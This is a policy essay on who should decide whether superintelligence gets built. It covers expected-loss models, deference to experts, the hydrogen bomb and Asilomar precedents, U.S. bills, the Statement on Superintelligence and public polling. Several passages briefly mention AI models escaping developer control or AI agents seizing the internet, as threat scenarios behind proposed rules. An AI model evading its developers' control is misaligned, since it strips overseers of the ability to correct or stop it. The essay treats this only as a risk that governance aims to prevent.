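Jeffrey's proposal leaves the choice to the people who use the forecast, and they may choose differently. A simple model shows why. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the danger turned out to be real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is real. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $pL$, so the precaution is worth paying for when

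$$pL > C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This follows from the rule Jeffrey used, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. Suppose the precaution costs 5 and a disaster would cost society 100, of which the firm that caused it would bear only 20. Everyone accepts a forecast that puts the chance of disaster at 10%.

| | Loss it would bear | Threshold for acting | Expected loss at 10% | Best choice |
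|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | 10 | Pay 5 for the precaution |
| Firm | 20 | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 2 | Do without it |

Both have the same information, and neither has made a mistake. More research would bring them into agreement only if it moved the forecast below 5% or above 25%. In between, they disagree because the firm would impose four-fifths of the loss on other people. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that an official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

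A government could change the firm's decision without telling it anything new. If the law made the firm pay for more than 50 of the loss, the firm's threshold would fall below 10% and it would take the precaution. But the firm can't pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to make it pay.

Caution is not always the better choice in this model. If the precaution is a delay that also postpones medical treatments, at a loss to society of 15, $C$ rises to 20 and society's threshold rises to 20%. At a forecast of 10%, society should then go ahead without the delay. The threshold also rises if the precaution might not work. A measure that prevents only half the expected loss is worth taking when the forecast is above 10%, rather than 5%, and a firm that pauses while its rivals continue may prevent very little of the loss.

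Extinction is harder to fit into the model. As $L$ grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, so anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss must accept any precaution, however burdensome and however small the probability. Few people would accept that conclusion. Jeffrey discussed a different rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He thought it too pessimistic for general use but suspected that it was right in some circumstances, and admitted nobody had worked out which ones. This matters for superintelligence because people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about which rule to use.

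### When outsiders should defer to AI experts

Outsiders still have to rely on experts for most facts, and politicians often do. In 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded with proposals for global governance. Fisher and Severini note that he presented the warning as the view of "scientists and experts", although experts were deeply divided.

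Fisher and Severini think deferring to experts is justified on technical questions, such as whether developers will run short of computing power. They are more doubtful about predictions that AI will transform society, because they think these depend on assumptions about history and technological change, such as how far ahead anyone can usefully predict and whether progress will be exponential. Computer scientists have no special training in these questions. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ largely in temperament, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of who counts as an expert.

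They are right about forecasts for the middle of the century, where historians and economists may have as much to contribute as programmers. Their argument is weaker for forecasts a year or two ahead, because company leaders' forecasts over that range have been fairly good, though the dates they predicted were somewhat too early. So outsiders should defer to company researchers more about next year's models than about 2050, while allowing for the researchers' own interests.

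The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans draw a distinction that helps in thinking about who else might qualify. They separate contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently without doing it. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the subject. Of nine researchers who read the answers, seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

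A government official doesn't need to be able to train a frontier model to question the people who do. She does need a long time with them, which few officials get, and she also risks absorbing their assumptions along with their vocabulary.

Collins and Evans also recognise expertise gained through experience, without formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists understood radiation but not how hill sheep graze, so they gave sheep farmers impractical advice. The farmers did know, but the scientists were slow to listen. Nurses and teachers could be in a similar position when AI companies predict what their systems will do to hospitals and schools.

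Nobody yet has contributory expertise in superintelligence, because nobody has built one. The best researchers are experts on present systems and can only make informed guesses about a future one.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a good test of these ideas because the experts and the president disagreed openly in writing. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

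Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still advised against making that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil but wanted the country to renounce it only if the Soviet Union did the same.

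The committee's technical knowledge didn't lead directly to this advice. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the majority statement. According to Galison and Bernstein, he later attributed the change partly to the influence of James Conant, the president of Harvard, who opposed the bomb on moral grounds. Equally distinguished physicists, such as Teller and Ernest Lawrence, campaigned for the bomb.

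The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed on a list of technical premises and still split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, the chairman's memorandum to President Truman, sets out both sides. David Lilienthal thought the bomb would add nothing to American strength and would wreck the government's efforts for peace. Gordon Dean thought that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly on it. They disagreed partly about values and partly about how the Soviet government would behave, a factual question on which physicists have no special expertise.

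According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the scientists were exceeding their jurisdiction by suggesting strategy. But the chiefs also went beyond their own field by defending the bomb on diplomatic, psychological and moral grounds as well as military ones. Lilienthal's commission was more careful. It said openly that its advice was more than technical and recognised that the decision belonged to the President.

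On 31 January 1950 Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on the bomb would continue. He appealed to his responsibility as Commander in Chief to defend the country and did not claim to know better than his advisers. That was the right kind of answer to "what makes you boss?" But his process for reaching the decision was much less satisfactory. He had barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public, so voters heard little from the people who knew most. If democratic decisions deserve respect for the same reason as jury verdicts, a decision made without an open hearing deserves less respect.

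Truman's order also shows how research can settle a decision in advance. In a letter that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he directed the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from that April, quotes in its opening a warning that such a programme might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" about the bomb. The General Advisory Committee had already explained that nobody could find out whether the weapon worked without building and exploding one. Superintelligence poses the same problem if the only conclusive way to learn whether people can control it is to build it.

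The committee's forecast was good. In August 1950, the laboratory responsible, Los Alamos, still couldn't say whether any such weapon was feasible (Los Alamos, 1950). Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design the following year, and the United States exploded a 10.4-megaton device in November 1952.

Historians and participants still dispute whether the committee's advice was also good. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the committee had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness. Nobody can check what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice, so the case can't show whether scientists or presidents generally make better decisions. It does show that experts can correctly forecast what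 is possible without settling what to do, and that everyone involved understood the difference.

Truman could also have stopped the American programme by refusing to approve it, because the state owned the laboratories and employed the scientists. Today's governments lack that power because private companies are using their own money to try to build superintelligence and can continue if a president does nothing.

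### Asilomar

The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 set the limits on their own research. They had recently learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. At the four-day meeting, about 140 people agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged riskier, and to rule out a few experiments altogether.

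Asilomar is the best evidence that experts can restrain themselves before a disaster forces them to. It also shows a sensible way to handle inductive risk. The biologists didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, so they began with strict precautions, and the authorities relaxed the rules a few years later when the feared accidents hadn't happened. In the cost-loss model, $C$ was low, because the researchers lost little except time during a delay of several months.

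This was easier than it would be for AI companies. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their own staff would have been the first to fall ill. Most American researchers depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. The biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas AI companies that slow down may disappoint investors who have already paid for data centres.

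Asilomar is much weaker evidence that experts should have the final say. The organisers limited the discussion mainly to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Most attendees were scientists with an interest in resuming the research. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for thinking about the consequences of their work but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Kennedy was right by Estlund's standard, even if the scientists chose good rules.

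People outside science got a say soon afterwards. When Harvard planned a laboratory for such experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work and appointed a board of residents to examine it. The members included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor, and none of them did this kind of research. After months of hearings, they concluded that the work could go ahead, with some safeguards stricter than the federal ones.

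## How legislatures and the public take part in the decision

The residents of Cambridge could question Harvard's biologists because their city council had the power to halt the work. A company usually doesn't need government approval to train a stronger AI model than any before it, so companies decide whether and when to try to build superintelligence unless a law or contract stops them.

### What present law can stop

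Contracts have occasionally got in the way. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own.

No U.S. federal law requires a permit to train an AI model. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to the congressional newspaper Roll Call. State laws such as California's SB 53 mainly require companies to publish and report information. The toughest federal action so far, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June, rested on export-control law. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the suspension order as a ban on access by foreign nationals. Export controls govern who receives a technology, so Anthropic could have kept training a stronger model throughout the 18-day suspension.

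Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could probably train a superintelligent system in Texas, use it only there and never need the Commission's consent.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could sway opinion. The rules exempt systems that the public can't use. The Chinese government can also stop a company without an AI law. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments firm Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

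All three governments can therefore interfere with a release more easily than with training. Even so, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The June order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

### What the Statement on Superintelligence requires

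The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Either the public or scientists could therefore keep the prohibition in place. The public's part is easy to overlook; for example, the opening of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on the day the statement launched, mentions only the scientists.

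Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. That describes the first condition well but not the second, under which even a perfectly safe superintelligence would stay illegal if people did not want one.

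Requiring two approvals makes it less likely that a dangerous project will go ahead and more likely that a safe one won't. Suppose scientists would wrongly approve a dangerous project 10% of the time and the public 50% of the time, while they would approve a safe one 80% and 60% of the time. If the two groups judge independently, the chances that both approve are

$$0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\% \;\text{ (dangerous)} \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\% \;\text{ (safe)}$$

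With these invented numbers, the prohibition would hold back a safe project about half the time. Supporters are willing to accept that because people can reconsider a refusal later but may be unable to undo a mistaken approval. In practice, the public would rely partly on scientists' judgment, so its approval would add less protection than the first figure suggests.

### Who would certify the two conditions

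The Statement doesn't say who would decide when its conditions are met. To measure scientific consensus, somebody would have to choose the scientists, the question and the level of agreement. Suppose the test was that 90% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. At most 62% could have put the chance below 1%, well short of the required 90%, so the prohibition would have stayed in place, though a less demanding question might have allowed it to be lifted.

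The phrase "will be done safely" adds a difficulty because it is a prediction about behaviour. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. They would need to judge the developer as well as the technique, and most have no special knowledge of how companies behave.

Signatures can't measure public buy-in. The Statement has passed 71,000, which is about one for every 115,000 people alive. A referendum would be a better measure, and Austria has used one to stop a finished technology. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening the completed Zwentendorf nuclear power station, which never produced nuclear power. The vote was binding and clear, but it came after the country had paid for the plant. "Strong" buy-in also needs a numerical threshold, because few people would have used that word for a 50.5% vote in favour of opening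 the plant.

A national vote would also leave out most of the people whom superintelligence would affect. The Statement does not specify whether its condition would be met if Americans approved and Indians did not. A legislature could not enact the Statement with these gaps, though they matter little in a short text meant to unite people who disagree about much else. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the Statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

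### The case for a prohibition and the case against

Supporters of a ban argue that no one should impose a risk of extinction on people who have not accepted it, and that a government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". The seller would then bear the burden of proof, as with new medicines.

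The most detailed plan for enforcing a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitored those above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have access to the chips. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these let a developer do more with the same computing power.

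The plan is probably enforceable for hardware, because few companies can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Research would be much harder to control, since an algorithm can fit in an email. The limit on training computation is also strict, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the limit.

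The most common objection to a pause is that rival countries would keep going. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by one country alone wouldn't work, and estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They also admit that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and accepting some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

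Their plan does little for the Statement's second condition. An executive council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Two governments could therefore end up controlling a prohibition made in the public's name, and one of them, China, does not hold competitive national elections.

The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. A fixed date is easier to verify than a consensus, but nobody can know in advance that developers will be ready by then.

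### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is the oldest of the main American proposals. It would require developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

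The bill sets no pass mark for its tests, because they are meant to inform Congress, which would decide later what to do. A developer that cooperated could therefore release a model even after terrible results. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, and it would also have to propose options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The process would give elected politicians evidence that only the companies hold today. But the ban on release applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model itself.

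The main federal bill of 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier that holds a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On the simplest reading, a model with benefits $B$ and a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that would cost $L$ passes if

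$$B > pL$$

If a model was expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster, it would pass a cost-benefit test as long as the chance of disaster was below 2%. Whether to accept a 1.9% chance of such a disaster is a value judgment, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. Congress would be leaving that judgment to a private firm chosen for its technical skill.

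The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. These powers suit an emergency, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control, but they suit superintelligence less well because a company might work towards it for years without the danger ever looking imminent.

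The bill also leaves a gap for companies that try to build superintelligence before selling anything, because its stricter duties apply only to developers with both high spending and high revenue. A company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need a verifier, or even a published safety framework. The start-up Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024 with roughly the plan of selling no product before superintelligence itself. Officials could raise the revenue threshold but not lower it.

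### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

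Hashim (2026) sets out objections to the bill in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court must consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. He is only partly right, because the court would have to find a catastrophic risk before it could block anything.

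There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can switch off a company's products at will, as it did in June, can also do so for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting the Secretary act first and the developer appeal, which is safer when a model is already doing damage. Hashim also reports that Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic responded to the backlash by promising to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

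### A ban, and a divided Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department and get its approval before a public release. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

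The bill's weakest part is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to AGI than to what most people mean by superintelligence, and a court might decide that the best models of 2026 already qualify. The new department's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligence, so it could then be responsible for destroying products that millions of people use at work.

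Neither party's leaders in Congress had agreed on a bill by the autumn. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote in mid-September, but that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing before the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

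### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera). Two months earlier, technology executives had urged the UN to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Guterres can propose a framework but can't impose one, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind governments. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The framework could still be useful if it led to shared inspections or a common definition of a dangerous model, which a later treaty would need.

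| Proposal | Who would judge | Who could block | Grounds for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Either of them | No consensus on safety, or no public support |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy, then Congress | Department of Energy | The developer refuses to take part in testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, subject to appeal in court | Imminent catastrophic risk |
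| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators and a federal court | The court, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk above a set level of harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department with expert advisers | Congress through the ban, and the department for other advanced AI | The system meets the definition, or breaks the department's rules |
| Guterres's framework | An independent body, not yet designed | Nobody, unless governments agree | Not yet decided |

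Only the Statement gives the public a direct say. Under the bills, voters would have to rely on their representatives, and most of the bills would not let a regulator refuse superintelligence merely because the public did not want it.

### What polls find

The Future of Life Institute supports its Statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combines people who thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, and so might accept it one day, with people who thought nobody should ever build it. The institute also described the status quo as fast, unregulated development, which makes it sound unattractive. The poll is good evidence that few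 Americans want companies to race ahead unsupervised, but weaker evidence of support for the Statement's exact terms.

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its survey panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. The gap between experts and the public was wider on whether AI would make people better at difficult decisions, which 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected.

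The Pew Research Center had asked a very similar question in 2024 and found a much wider gap. Of 5,410 American adults, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 56% of about 1,000 AI experts. About a third of Pew's public respondents chose the answer "equally positive and negative", and the two surveys used different samples, so the results don't show that the public warmed to AI in between. In Pew's survey, the public and the experts largely agreed about regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that government would regulate AI too little than too much.

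### What polls miss

People's views of AI's effects don't determine what they would consent to. Someone may expect AI to do more good than harm and still refuse a small chance of extinction. Another person may think the cures AI might bring are worth losing his job. Pollsters could ask about these trade-offs directly, such as how long a delay people would accept to halve a stated risk.

Polls also give a strong opinion and a passing one the same weight. Hardly any Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, so few are likely to base their vote on it.

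Many people also answer polls without knowing how fast AI is advancing. The public on the institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2037, seven years later than the experts, whose forecast already looked too late. The public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, against 62% among experts. The public is less enthusiastic about AI than the experts but thinks such a disaster is less likely. Better information could make people more cautious or more enthusiastic, and a poll of their current views can't show which.

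### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would think about a question if they had time to study it. The organisers choose members at random, usually balancing age, sex and region. The members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations.

Several groups have consulted the public about AI on a small scale. During the Bletchley summit of 2023, a British panel of 11 people followed public events about AI and made recommendations to government and industry. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, brought 60 randomly chosen residents together for three weekends to discuss Europe's approach to AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project held an online consultation in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic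 trained an experimental model to follow them. None of the participants had the power to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

A citizens' assembly can lead to a binding decision, as one did in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee reviewed the proposals, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change. An assembly on superintelligence could likewise lead to a referendum or a vote in parliament, which would give a credible measure of public support in at least one country.

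Whoever selects the expert witnesses for a citizens' assembly on AI can steer the result, and many of the best-informed witnesses work for the companies. The Irish process also took about two years from the assembly's first meeting to the new law, and the companies forecast that superintelligence could arrive sooner.

### The case for leaving the choice to companies

Speed is the best argument for company discretion, because a company can withdraw a model the same afternoon it finds a dangerous flaw. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The sponsors of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill pleaded for a vote almost a year after introducing it. In that time, the length of the tasks AI could complete would have grown more than fivefold at the doubling rate the UN panel reported.

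Companies also know more about their models than legislators do, because their researchers see the unreleased ones. A legislator who writes a test into law may therefore choose the wrong test. In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei warned of "safety theater", rules that waste time without making anything safer. Such rules can do harm by diverting skilled people from real problems to paperwork.

Competition is a further check, because when several developers try different safety methods, customers and researchers can compare them and copy the best. Rivals also have a strong motive to expose each other's failures. A single national rule, by contrast, can commit every developer to the same mistake. Heavy rules tend to favour firms that can afford lawyers, which is why the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses that the FRONTIER Act would spare smaller innovators.

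Requiring public approval would also conflict with the principle that people in a free society may generally do research and sell what they make without first persuading a majority. Many useful inventions would have lost an early vote. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. A government with the power to decide who may build superintelligence might also keep the technology for itself, which would concentrate power.

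These arguments are strong for ordinary AI products, where a bad decision mostly hurts the company and its customers, and others can learn from it. They are weaker for superintelligence because a single failure could harm everyone, including people who never bought anything. Speed is valuable only if the company uses it to stop, and competition discourages stopping. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and each values the outcomes as follows, with A's score first:

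| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 2, although they would each score 3 if they both slowed down. A limit that binds both companies helps, while better knowledge or good intentions help only if they change the scores.

### Amodei's request for a slowdown

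Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development in an essay on 12 September 2026, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that he warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within six months. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

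The appeal is notable because Amodei had written in January that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. Eight months later he thought the danger serious enough to try persuading them. Although he makes the case for company discretion as well as anyone, he had concluded that his own company could not safely set its pace alone.

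His plan depended on outsiders for its evaluators and the antitrust exemption. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. This rule is sensible because companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also coordinate on prices or shut out newcomers.

The plan still left the most important choice, how much to slow down, for the companies to agree among themselves. Anthropic's draft bill, which surfaced a month later, would have made it hard for the government to impose a slower pace on a company that refused. In return for the exemption, a legislature could also require the companies to publish the limits they had agreed on. It could let the exemption expire after a year unless lawmakers renewed it, so that elected representatives would regularly have to vote on the pace.
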